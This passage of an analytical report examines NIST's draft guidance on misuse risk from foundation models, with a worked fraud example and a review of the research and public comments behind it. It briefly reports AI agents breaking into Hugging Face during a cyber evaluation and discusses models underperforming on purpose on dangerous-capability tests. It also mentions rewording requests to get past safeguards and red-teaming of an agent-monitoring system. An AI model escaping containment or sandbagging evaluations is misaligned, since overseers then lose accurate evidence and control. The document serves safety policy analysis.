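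*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Northfield's tests suggest that its safeguards remove 60 percent of the risk its model adds, which reduces the $0.5 million to $0.2 million. The expected loss from the fraud is then $1.2 million, of which only $0.2 million is due to the model. The developer assesses residual risk separately for each planned release, because a trial with selected customers and a public launch give different people access to the model.

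Northfield's estimate might be too optimistic. Once the model is public, the fraud ring has months to look for ways around the safeguards, so the safeguards may remove only 40 percent of the added risk. That would leave $0.3 million of added risk, 50 percent more than Northfield expected.

A *margin of safety* allows for such errors by leaving a buffer between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk it may face afterwards. Suppose Northfield would accept a marginal risk of up to $0.25 million, another invented number. Based on its $0.2 million estimate, it would release the model and end up above its limit. With a margin of $0.1 million, it would plan for a risk of $0.3 million and improve the safeguards or limit the release first. The institute suggests considering a larger margin when a harm is more severe or less certain, but gives no formula for choosing one.

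If the risk is still too high, the developer decides whether to modify or delay the release. It records its safeguards and the evidence for them, the level of access each planned release gives, the risk it assessed, and why it judged that risk to be within its tolerance.

### After release: monitor, respond and disclose

The sixth objective, *monitor and respond to misuse*, has more practices than any other. Once people are using the model, possibly through other companies as well as the developer's own service, the developer looks for misuse while protecting users' privacy. For instance, automated systems can scan activity and people can check what they flag. Northfield could discover this way that its safeguards were stopping less fraud than it had expected from its tests.

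Monitoring is harder when a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The institute suggests that these developers set up a channel for learning about misuse and cooperate with the platforms that host modified versions. It also notes that a developer has very few ways to withdraw a model once its weights are widely available. Before releasing the weights, a developer could offer the model through its own service to see how people use it.

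When misuse happens, staff should already know who is responsible for responding. The developer also plans how it will strengthen safeguards and how the incident will affect later models. For serious risks, it can practice its response in drills.

The other practices help people report problems. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends protecting and rewarding those who do, and running a bounty program for researchers who find flaws. It also recommends a *safe harbor* policy, in which the developer promises not to sue outside researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Without such a promise, a researcher who tests a safeguard may be breaking the developer's terms of service.

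The records include descriptions of monitoring and incident response, and policies for reporting, safe harbor and bounties. Another record is for internal use, though an outside evaluator would learn a great deal from it. It covers possible weaknesses in the developer's tests and safeguards, failings in its risk management, and errors it has found in its own disclosures.

For the seventh objective, *disclosure*, the developer uses its records from the earlier objectives to publish regular transparency reports, for example with each major version of a model. The reports cover its test methods and results, its safeguards, relevant facts about the training data, and how it made its decisions. They also explain how companies that build on the model should manage misuse. The developer can leave out details that would endanger the public or make a safeguard useless.

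The institute recommends that developers give other developers and companies in the supply chain at least as much detail as the documentation lists call for, where appropriate. It makes an exception for classified or highly sensitive information, which might go only to national security authorities. Developers should also share verified reports of misuse with incident databases and one another. Besides the transparency report, each developer keeps a summary of who receives which kinds of information and a description of how it reports incidents.

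### The two specialized appendices

The last two appendices apply the general procedure to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse. They take up nearly half of the document's pages before the notes. NIST said it intended them to help developers put the guidelines into practice in high-priority areas.

The chemical and biological appendix and the cyber appendix have the same three parts, on identifying risk, evaluating a model's abilities, and managing the risk. Each part ends with a list of opportunities and challenges. The chemical and biological appendix closes with a table that sorts broad types of ability by their likely benefits and harms. This appendix relies more on cooperation with the government, which has information about threats that companies lack, while the cyber appendix draws more on existing work by security professionals. In both, the institute mostly describes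 what organizations "can" or "may" do.

### No threshold for release

The institute sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so a developer that completes all seven objectives must still choose its own. Northfield chose $0.25 million. A competitor that chose $0.4 million could follow the same steps, reach the same estimates and release the model even if its safeguards removed only 40 percent of the added risk.

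This approach comes from the AI RMF, where NIST describes *risk tolerance* as an organization's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST expects tolerances to vary with the law, the use of a system and an organization's priorities. In the misuse guidance, it adds that a tolerance may change over time, for example when expected benefits increase. Northfield could therefore raise its limit if it came to expect greater benefits from its model.

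There are good reasons not to set one number for everyone. A limit in dollars makes some sense for fraud but very little for a biological weapon, and a precise limit may not be useful when the estimates are so uncertain. But the developer chooses the tolerance while other people bear much of the risk. In the example, Northfield earns money from the model and another company loses the $50 million. NIST acknowledges that residual risk directly affects users and communities, and that a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply where questions about tolerance are unresolved. It also states that development and deployment should stop safely when risks are unacceptable, including when they are catastrophic. Without a threshold, however, the developer usually has to judge whether its own model has reached that point.

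The wording also gives developers discretion. In 29 of the 94 recommendations, the main instruction is to "consider" something, and the word appears in five others.

| Objective | Practices | Recommendations | Main instruction is "consider" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risk | 3 | 19 | 7 |
| Plan | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Protect the model | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Measure | 2 | 17 | 4 |
| Mitigate | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Monitor and respond | 5 | 18 | 4 |
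| Disclose | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 94 | 29 |

The wording is softest in the objectives on protecting the model and mitigating risk, where more than half of the recommendations take this form. Under the practice about choosing a release strategy, three out of four recommendations do, including the one on a margin of safety. A developer could think about a margin, decide against it and still have followed that recommendation. The institute is more direct about disclosure, though its instructions there are just as voluntary.

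### Seven difficulties

The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists seven difficulties in managing misuse risk before it describes its practices. Each could make Northfield's calculation wrong.

| Difficulty | How it could affect the fraud example |
|---|---|
| Foundation models have many uses | Northfield may overlook a more serious kind of misuse altogether |
| A model is only one element of the risk | Moving the money may be the hard part, and the model may not help with it |
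| Dangerous abilities are hard to predict | The forecast before training may be far too low or too high |
| Attackers are hard to imitate | The red team may lack the ring's time, contacts or experience |
| Test results may not carry over to the real world | A model that deceives volunteers may fail with a company's accountants |
| Expertise can be scarce | Northfield may have nobody who knows how such frauds work |
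| Safeguards are often brittle | A reworded request may get past them, so the 60 percent may not last |

Test results are only weakly linked to what happens in the real world, and this affects almost every later step. The institute notes that a model's performance on one task may reveal little about its performance on another, even when the two seem related. A simple test may also suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. The two biology experiments of February 2026 fit this warning, since results at the computer differed from those in the laboratory.

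Tests can also underestimate risk, because users may find better ways to apply a model after its release, and attackers may learn to get around its safeguards. Elicitation and a margin of safety help, but a developer can't calculate how large the margin should be without some idea of how wrong its tests tend to be. To find out, it would need to compare earlier predictions with real misuse, and the institute notes that methods for monitoring real misuse are unsettled.

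A developer can reduce some of these problems by hiring experts or giving a red team more time. But it can't safely or ethically carry out a real attack to see whether a model would help, and even a large company can't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model. The institute accepts that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science, and that its practices may then mainly help developers make progress toward them.

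## Which research methods did the misuse guidance take up?

Before the guidance appeared, researchers had tried to measure how much a test can underestimate what a model later does. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft cites two of these studies in an endnote to its recommendation on a margin of safety. With endnotes like this, readers can trace a method from a research paper into the guidance and see what changed.

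The draft's 111 endnotes cite research papers, government documents, company reports and news articles. In the main text, 21 of the 94 recommendations have an endnote. These include eight of the 12 recommendations on disclosure but only one of the 17 on measuring misuse risk, the part of the process that depends most on research. The institute cites more of the measurement literature in the appendices.

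An endnote shows that the institute's staff knew about a paper and considered it relevant, but not that they got the recommendation from it, so a reader has to compare the two. Some recommendations without an endnote also closely match published research.

### Elicitation and the margin of safety

Developers can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, for example by connecting it to a search engine, writing better prompts, or having it produce many answers and pick the best. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how large such improvements are.

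Because benchmarks use different scales, they converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose an improvement raises the score of a model trained with an amount of computing *C*. Without the improvement, a model would need a larger amount, *C′*, to reach the same score. The gain is *C′/C*. In one of their examples, a model with 6 billion parameters and a second model that checked its solutions to math problems together outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 26.

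Most of the improvements had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1 percent would be $500,000 and 0.01 percent would be $5,000. At those prices, many people who could not afford to train such a model could still improve one.

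These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They relied on one paper for each technique, whose authors may have picked tests that favored the technique. Many improvements helped only in a narrow area, such as arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure but considered the figures informative as a group.

*Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (METR, 2024) reports experiments on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The agents were built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, OpenAI's further training raised their performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's attempts to add more with better prompts and tools produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant.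 This is more reassuring than the 2023 estimates, because it suggests that outsiders may struggle to improve a model much once a competent developer has fine-tuned it. But METR made only modest efforts, and a determined attacker might try harder.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that safety evaluators should use the best improvements available, treat their results as a lower bound, and consider a "safety buffer". With a buffer, a developer acts at a lower level of ability than the one it considers dangerous. For example, if Northfield thought a model would be dangerous once it could solve 50 of 100 hacking tasks, Northfield might add safeguards once it could solve 30.

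All three lessons have a counterpart in the guidance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells evaluators to "maximize model performance", one of its most direct instructions, but gives no endnote for it. It also tells them to allow for attackers who can put in more effort. The buffer became the margin of safety. The institute cites both studies there, but only asks developers to "consider" leaving a margin.

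The main thing the guidance leaves out is how large an improvement to expect. Someone who reads only the guidance can't tell whether to allow for a slight improvement or for one worth 20 times the training compute. The institute also moved the buffer, which Davidson and colleagues applied to test results, and placed it between the risk a developer estimates and the risk it anticipates in the real world. It is much easier for an outsider to check how many tasks a model solved than to check an estimate of risk.

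The cyber appendix is more practical. Citing METR's guidelines on elicitation, the institute suggests that evaluators improve prompts and tools on a set of practice tasks and then measure performance on a separate set. Otherwise, they may fit their setup to the test questions and overestimate the model's abilities.

Researchers were still working on elicitation in 2026. METR (2026) reported on how different *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, affect METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete. The figures from 2023 come from models that are several generations old, so a developer can't apply them directly to a current model.

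### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Phuong and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, published an early set of tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tried them on the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas:

- persuasion and deception;
- cybersecurity;
- self-proliferation, which includes a model's ability to obtain resources and set up copies of itself;
- self-reasoning, which is its ability to reason about itself and its own situation.

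They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

The institute cites this paper only once, in an endnote on transparency reports rather than in the practice on evaluating capabilities. The endnote lists it beside two developers' system cards as an example of publishing methods and results. The guidance covers cybersecurity at length and touches on persuasion in connection with phishing and other deception. The paper also includes tests for self-proliferation and self-reasoning, but the guidance doesn't recommend testing for either.

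The institute made fuller use of research on biological risk. In the chemical and biological appendix, it cites the RAND and OpenAI experiments of 2024 and gives advice on how to run an uplift study. Researchers should:

- include enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to worry about;
- test participants' skills at the start instead of asking them to rate themselves;
- keep the two groups from sharing information;
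- allow several attempts at laboratory tasks, because people often improve a great deal after failing;
- look closely at the best performers, who may pose a serious risk even if the average barely changes.

This advice would have helped with a known weakness of OpenAI's study, which could detect only very large effects. The institute kept much of the method here, but it presents these points as considerations and leaves the developer to decide which effects are worrying.

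The institute's 2025 guidance asked developers to avoid doing harm when they measure dangerous abilities, and its cyber appendix described tests in "isolated, simulated, or otherwise non-harmful contexts". In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which investigated the agents' behavior, has also published work whose title describes AI research abilities as "getting harder to measure". Developers who use the guidance therefore need harder test tasks and stronger containment than it describes.

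### How Appendix C classifies tests

Appendix C helps evaluators work out what a test can tell them. The institute classifies tests by five characteristics.

| Characteristic | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Environment | Written questions; written questions with tools; a computer system; interaction with people; the physical world; a simulation |
| Grading | Comparison with a known answer; judgment against a rubric; the effect on the environment, such as whether a program works |
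| Human involvement | The model works alone; a person works with the model |
| Conclusion | How well the model does a realistic task; how it compares with another model or with people |
| Closeness to misuse | Nearly the same task; a safe substitute; one step of the task; a task that needs similar abilities; an easier task |

The classification makes it easier to see why the findings of two studies differ. OpenAI's 2024 biology experiment and the 2025 laboratory trial were both uplift studies, but they used different environments and grading, so a reader can infer very little from the shared label about what either could prove.

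How close a test is to actual misuse also affects which results count as evidence. Suppose Northfield wants to know whether its model can find serious flaws in large, real programs. It starts with an easier task from Appendix C, finding flaws in short pieces of code. Before the test, its experts think there is a 20 percent chance that the model can do the harder task. They expect a model with that ability to pass the easier test 95 percent of the time. They expect a model without it to pass 60 percent of the time, because short pieces of code are so much simpler.

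Imagine 100 models like this one:

| | Pass the easier test | Fail the easier test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models that can do the harder task | 19 | 1 |
| 80 models that can't | 48 | 32 |
| Share that can do the harder task | 19 of 67 (28%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |

If Northfield's model fails the test, the chance that it has the dangerous ability drops from 20 to 3 percent, so failure is strong evidence of low risk. If it passes, the chance rises only to 28 percent, and Northfield mostly learns that it needs a more realistic test.

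This reasoning depends on good elicitation. Suppose poor prompts reduced the pass rates to 60 percent for models that can do the harder task and 30 percent for those that can't. Then 8 of the 20 capable models would fail, along with 56 of the other 80. After a failure, the chance that Northfield's model was capable would be 8 in 64, or 12.5 percent, which is four times as high as with good prompts. Northfield might therefore stop testing when it shouldn't.

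The experts also have to be right that the easier task is easier for a model, since a task's difficulty can differ between people and models. The method is only useful while models still fail the easier task. In the chemical and biological appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that easier tasks are often of limited use in those fields because leading models already match human experts on them. Developers of current models will often have to go straight to the more expensive tests.

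### How much access do evaluators need?

Outside evaluators often study a model as its customers do, by sending it requests and reading the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined the limits of this *black-box* access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An evaluator with *white-box* access can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further. *Outside-the-box* access gives an evaluator information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as its training data and internal test results.

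Casper and colleagues list 15 evaluation techniques. Four need only black-box access, seven more need white-box access, and the remaining four need outside-the-box access. The paper reviews existing research, so it doesn't measure how many additional dangerous flaws a team would find with deeper access. It argues that some flaws rarely show up in response to the requests a tester thinks of sending, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without correcting the underlying problem.

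Casper and colleagues concluded that evaluators should disclose how much access they had and that they need more when the public wants closer scrutiny. They also addressed the objection that deeper access makes theft easier. For instance, a developer can let evaluators run any analysis on a model without letting them copy its weights. When they published the paper, they sent NIST a comment on these questions in response to its request for information.

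The institute cites the paper where it asks developers to "consider" giving a red team additional access, as one way to offset a real attacker's advantages. Casper and colleagues wanted access to help evaluators understand a model and check its developer's work, but in the guidance it makes up for a red team's shortage of time or skill. The guidance follows their point about disclosure more closely, since the institute wants red-teaming records to include the team's level of access.

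*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests provide evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough. The institute didn't make even black-box access a condition for outside evaluation. It only asks developers to consider supporting researchers they have vetted, for example by giving them versions of a model with fewer safeguards.

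By 2026, some evaluators were doing work that a customer could not have done without the company's cooperation. METR's publications include a red-teaming exercise on OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and an assessment of how far AI has accelerated research at Anthropic. But these cases don't give evaluators a general right of access, and the misuse guidance still lets developers decide whether to grant access.

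### Marginal risk

The institute's decision to cover only marginal risk is the easiest of its choices to trace to research. The guidance cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) in five endnotes, including the one on the guidance's scope.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote about open models, whose weights anyone can download. There was sharp disagreement about how dangerous these models were, partly because people compared the models with different things. A model that explains how a disease spreads may look dangerous compared with a model that refuses, but less so compared with an encyclopedia. The researchers proposed six steps for analyzing a particular kind of misuse, most of which have a close match in the guidance.

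| Step in the paper | Counterpart in the misuse guidance |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat, the attackers and their resources | Threat profiles |
| Establish the risk that exists without open models | A baseline that includes the tools attackers already have |
| Describe existing defenses | Existing barriers and society's preparedness |
| Look for evidence of added risk | An assessment of marginal risk |
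| Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk | Updated estimates when the world becomes more or less vulnerable |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Attention to uncertainty when using and communicating estimates |

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to check seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. Six were incomplete, so on their own they didn't show that open models increased the risk to society, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

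They also made two preliminary analyses of their own. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models had made these images much easier to produce and people had already suffered harm.

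The institute changed two things when it adopted the framework. First, the researchers wanted analysts to anticipate how defenses would develop, while the institute, in the main text of its guidance, mostly asks for updates once conditions have changed. Second, the researchers warned that their framework was not complete enough for deciding whether to release a model, because it didn't weigh benefits against risks and couldn't account for dangers nobody had thought of. The institute nevertheless uses marginal risk to define the scope of the entire guidance, including its advice on release. It mentions benefits when it discusses safeguards and risk tolerance, but gives no method for weighing them.

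One of the framework's first results was a low estimate of the risk that criminals would use open models to automate the search for security flaws. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had done this successfully, and they assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. A developer can't take that assumption for granted after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. The framework has held up better than the estimate, which a developer would have to redo with current models and defenses.

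### Securing model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer to steal a model's weights. It estimated which kinds of attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced governments. It also defined five security levels and proposed measures for reaching each. A developer could use the levels and measures to choose which attackers it wanted to stop and check whether its defenses were good enough.

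The institute cites the report when it recommends considering how motivated and sophisticated a thief might be and using protections designed for AI models. It adds some concrete measures but leaves out the report's five levels, asking only for security "commensurate with risk". Two companies could both claim to meet that standard even if one could stop a foreign intelligence service and the other could stop only a careless employee.

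The institute still alludes to the levels in the chemical and biological appendix, where it suggests that a developer may not need "the highest levels of information security" unless its threat assessment points to sophisticated attackers with ample resources. It doesn't explain what those levels are. Because the institute never issued a final version, a developer in 2026 still has to go to RAND's report for a scale to measure its security.

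### Protection for outside researchers

The institute cites Longpre and colleagues (2024) for its safe harbor policy. Their paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed two promises to public-interest researchers: a legal safe harbor to protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one to protect their accounts.

The institute adopted both promises almost unchanged, and without the word "consider". It changed this proposal less than any other examined here. The proposal was easier to adopt than most because it already recommended what companies should do, so the institute didn't have to turn an uncertain measurement into an instruction.

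The guidance did leave out a check on the developer's judgment. Longpre and colleagues had also suggested involving independent institutions in decisions about researchers' access, or giving researchers a fair way to appeal a suspension. Under the guidance, the developer writes the rules and decides whether someone has followed them, which matters most when a researcher finds something embarrassing. A developer's promise also can't bind prosecutors or other companies. The guidance itself doesn't protect researchers, so in 2026 a careful researcher still has to read each developer's policy before starting.

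### Corrections after release

Some dangers only become apparent once people are using a model. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out how a developer could respond, from limiting particular users or features to withdrawing the model. They wanted companies to prepare these measures in advance, much as companies prepare for cyberattacks, and to work with regulators and standards bodies on a common approach for the industry.

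The institute cites the paper in a recommendation to plan responses to new kinds of misuse, "such as strengthening safeguards or implementing new ones". These are among the mildest options. In an appendix, the institute mentions stronger ones, including returning to an earlier version of a model or taking it out of service if the risk is extreme. The institute left out a plan that connects these options. It doesn't ask developers to decide in advance which events would lead to which correction, and its guidance has no counterpart to the proposed industry-wide approach.

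O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to models that people use through a service the developer controls. They recognized that most of their corrections would be unenforceable once anyone could download the weights. The institute acknowledges the same problem, which remains in 2026 because developers can't recall downloaded copies.

### Three methods missing from the guidance

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Northfield's main claim might be that its model adds less than $0.25 million a year to expected fraud losses. Supporting claims would cover the model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards and the speed of its monitoring. Each claim would come with evidence and the most serious objections to it. A reviewer could then see which claim, if false, would invalidate the whole argument.

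The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks for some elements of a safety case but doesn't recommend safety cases themselves. Under its guidance, developers should justify their choice of safeguards, explain how their tests relate to misuse, and record why they judged the remaining risk acceptable. But these records can stay separate, and nobody has to connect them or look for gaps between them.

The institute also leaves out *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. All the tests in Appendix C evaluate a model by its answers or their effects. The institute evidently had the relevant research at hand, since Casper and colleagues call interpretability one of the main benefits of white-box access. They argue it can give evaluators stronger assurance about what a model knows and can do.

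The institute also doesn't recommend testing whether a model underperforms on purpose, although it warns in the chemical and biological appendix against wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It generally attributes poor results to evaluators' lack of time, skill or tools. Its advice to train a model further during testing could happen to expose deliberate underperformance, because further training can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show.

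This omission affects misuse risk directly. Northfield could treat failure on the easier coding task as strong evidence only because it assumed that a capable model would nearly always pass. If capable models sometimes failed deliberately, a low score would be much weaker evidence of safety, and a criminal might later get the model to use its full ability.

| Method | Source | What the institute recommends | What it lost or softened |
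|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation and safety buffer | Davidson and colleagues; METR | Get the best performance from the model; consider a margin of safety | The size of possible gains; a buffer based on test results |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Phuong and colleagues | Publish evaluation methods and results | Tests for self-proliferation and self-reasoning |
| Marginal risk | Kapoor and colleagues | Compare the model's risk with that of tools attackers already have | Anticipating new defenses; the warning that the framework can't settle release decisions |
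| Security of model weights | Nevo and colleagues | Match security to the risk of theft | Five security levels with measures for each |
| Evaluators' access | Casper and colleagues | Record the red team's access; consider giving it more | Deep access as a condition for rigorous outside scrutiny |
| Safe harbor | Longpre and colleagues | Promise not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts | Independent checks on the company's decisions |
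| Corrections after release | O'Brien and colleagues | Plan responses to new kinds of misuse | A prepared range of corrections; a common approach for the industry |

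## What did public comments change in the misuse guidance?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute softened some of the methods in its first draft. In that draft, from July 2024, it told developers to rely on outside experts for red-teaming. In the second, from January 2025, it made a red team's independence one of several factors to weigh. The guidance also grew from 19 numbered pages before the endnotes to 58, and three new appendices take up 33 of those 58 pages.

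NIST credits the first round of comments with improving the draft but doesn't link any change to a particular commenter. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. That is hard to confirm because several groups asked for the same things, and NIST didn't borrow distinctive wording that would point to one of them. In most cases, the evidence shows only that a change matches a request.

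### What the first commenters wanted

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, objected in its comment that NIST was recommending practices for which no technical guidance or formal standards existed. It wanted NIST to label such practices "aspirational" and indicate when guidance might follow. Because Colorado had already drawn on NIST guidance in its AI law, SIIA also feared that regulators might require companies to follow practices that nobody yet knew how to carry out.

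The institute changed its description of each objective from "an aspirational outcome" in the first draft to "a target outcome" in the second. It addressed SIIA's concern in a new footnote on the limits of current science. But it didn't label individual practices, so a developer still can't tell from the list which ones are well established and which are experimental.

Supporters of open models thought the institute had written the draft with closed models in mind. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024), writing in a personal capacity, complained that it treated open-source AI as "an inconvenient afterthought". The AI Alliance objected to the advice on withdrawing models and monitoring their use, which developers of open models can hardly follow. It also argued that the companies using a model often understand the risks better than its developer does. For example, summarizing a restaurant's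 lunch menu and summarizing threats from a terrorist organization are the same technical task, but mistakes or misuse matter far more in the second case.

Civil-liberties groups wanted the institute to cover more kinds of harm. In a joint comment, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the research organization Data & Society objected to the explicit exclusion of bias, discrimination and hallucination, arguing that people can misuse a model to discriminate. They also argued that some of the harms the draft did cover fall unequally, since sexual images made without consent disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people. They wrote that developers need social scientists and affected groups, as well as technical experts, to understand such harms. The institute deleted the sentence that named the three exclusions but didn't add advice on any of them.

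In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for separate treatment of predictable risks and those that depend on context, attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents, a way to report incidents, and advice tailored to open and closed models. The second draft most closely matches the request on incident reporting. The AI Safety Institute had already recommended sending reports of misuse to incident databases, and it now expanded a practice on employee complaints to cover reports from the public. It added nothing on misuse that spreads between agents.

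### Marginal risk and open models

In its first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker "compared to alternative resources that are available to that actor", as one input to an assessment of impact. In the second draft, it limited the entire document to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". Northfield's calculation for the fraud ring would be the same under either draft, but only the second excludes existing risk from the guidance.

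This change matches requests from SIIA and the AI Alliance. Both cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which recommended considering marginal risk so that the government would not restrict open models more than comparable closed ones. The think tank TechFreedom made the same argument in *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*. The institute cites the NTIA report in the endnote to its new sentence about scope. However, NTIA and NIST are both part of the Commerce Department, so the institute could have adopted NTIA's approach without public prompting.

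The changes for open models are smaller than readers of NIST's announcement might expect. The institute added "if necessary" to the title of the objective on protecting a model from theft, which fits the AI Alliance's point that theft hardly matters when anyone may download the model. But the first draft had already limited this objective to cases where preventing theft was necessary to manage misuse. The institute also suggested that developers of open models set up a "feedback mechanism" to learn about misuse. This is the closest match in wording between the new draft and the AI Alliance's comment, which had asked for "output feedback mechanisms" for reporting problematic outputs more generally.

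TechFreedom had asked the institute to specify which practices apply to open models and which to closed ones, but the institute didn't. The developer of an open model still has to work through all 20 practices and decide which it can carry out.

### Guidance for other companies

In 2024, the institute wrote that other parties, such as companies that build on a model, were "not the focus of this document". It later replaced that passage with a section on eight groups, from cloud providers to the public. SIIA, the AI Alliance and CDT had all wanted broader coverage of this kind, so the change can't be credited to any one of them.

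The AI Alliance had also wanted NIST to explain how to divide responsibility for evaluating risk among developers, the companies that adapt their models, and users. The new section mostly lists steps each group can take. For example, an app store can set terms of service that reduce misuse, and a company adapting a model can start from the information its developer shares. The section doesn't specify who should have tested for the danger if a criminal misuses an app built on Northfield's model.

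### Firmer advice on testing

The institute strengthened several of its instructions on testing. In the first draft, it asked evaluators to test systems that were "reasonably optimized" for the task, but in the second it told them to "maximize" the model's performance. The first draft also allowed a developer to rely on test results from an existing model if the new one performed similarly on a broad range of evaluations. The institute recommends testing the new model itself in the main text of the second draft.

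The new appendices contain most of the added detail. The first draft mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks but had no separate advice for either. In the cyber appendix, the institute distinguishes three ways a model could increase the damage from attacks:

- *automation*, which lets each attacker attempt more attacks;
- *attainment*, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed;
- *accessibility*, which lets more people attempt attacks.

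The chemical and biological appendix links the controls a developer might use to how dangerous a model's ability is. For help with combining scientific literature, which has many legitimate uses, checking a user's identity may be enough. For help with laboratory work, the developer might also confirm that the user belongs to a recognized institution. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for help spreading a dangerous agent, so the developer might highly restrict access to that ability.

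The institute's advice on red-teaming improved in one way and weakened in two. It now mentions subject expertise and diverse perspectives, in line with CDT and Data & Society, but it no longer makes outside experts the default. In 2024, the institute expected developers to verify that a well-resourced red team had failed before concluding that misuse was unlikely. In 2025, it asked them only to evaluate whether such a team could succeed. Neither SIIA nor the AI Alliance had requested either of the weaker versions in its comment.

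### Softer advice on release

The institute made its largest cuts to the advice on what a developer should do with its results.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to abilities, taking risk tolerance into account |
| Decision to release | "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" | "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments" |
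| Risk too high for release | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |
| No adequate safeguards | Possibly don't develop the model at all | Possibly delay its development |
| Outside accountability | Inform independent recipients who can publicize failings | Inform other developers and companies in the supply chain, as appropriate |

SIIA had singled out the objective on release as extremely difficult for any developer to meet and perhaps impossible for developers of open models. The first draft let each company choose its own risk tolerance, but SIIA expected people to read "managing" risk as reducing it to zero. It also warned that the recommended disclosures could expose companies to lawsuits and give attackers a roadmap. The institute's changes to the guidance on release and disclosure are consistent with these objections.

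Dropping the threshold could let a developer choose its risk tolerance after seeing its test results. Under the first draft, Northfield would have set and recorded its limit of $0.25 million while planning the model. Suppose it then estimated from its tests an added risk of $0.3 million. It would have had to improve the safeguards, hold back the model or openly revise its limit. Under the second draft, Northfield still has to explain why the risk is within its tolerance, but it doesn't have to record that tolerance in advance, so it could settle on $0.35 million after seeing the result and release the model.

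### More accurate, weaker or both?

The wording of the recommendations offers a rough check. This table extends the earlier count of recommendations whose main instruction is to "consider" something to the first draft:

| Objective | "Consider" in July 2024 | "Consider" in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risk | 4 of 10 | 7 of 19 |
| Plan | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 |
| Protect the model | 4 of 13 | 5 of 9 |
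| Measure | 6 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Mitigate | 3 of 7 | 5 of 9 |
| Monitor and respond | 4 of 16 | 4 of 18 |
| Disclose | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Total | 22 of 83 | 29 of 94 |

The share of soft instructions fell for the three objectives that are mainly about understanding the risk (identifying it, measuring it and monitoring misuse) and rose for the other four. The numbers are small, and one firm recommendation can matter more than several soft ones, but the pattern matches the changes in content, where the institute gave developers better advice on learning about a risk but asked less of them once they knew about it.

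SIIA's comment suggests a more favorable interpretation. If nobody can measure misuse risk reliably, a precise threshold implies more certainty than the science supports, and dropping it makes the guidance more accurate. This argument is stronger against a single limit for everyone than against each developer setting its own limit before testing. When measurements are poor, developers can more easily interpret the results in their own favor, so a limit chosen in advance is more useful. The weaker language on independent red teams is harder to defend on scientific grounds, because outside experts can use the same imperfect methods as a developer's own staff.

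### What the second round still asked for

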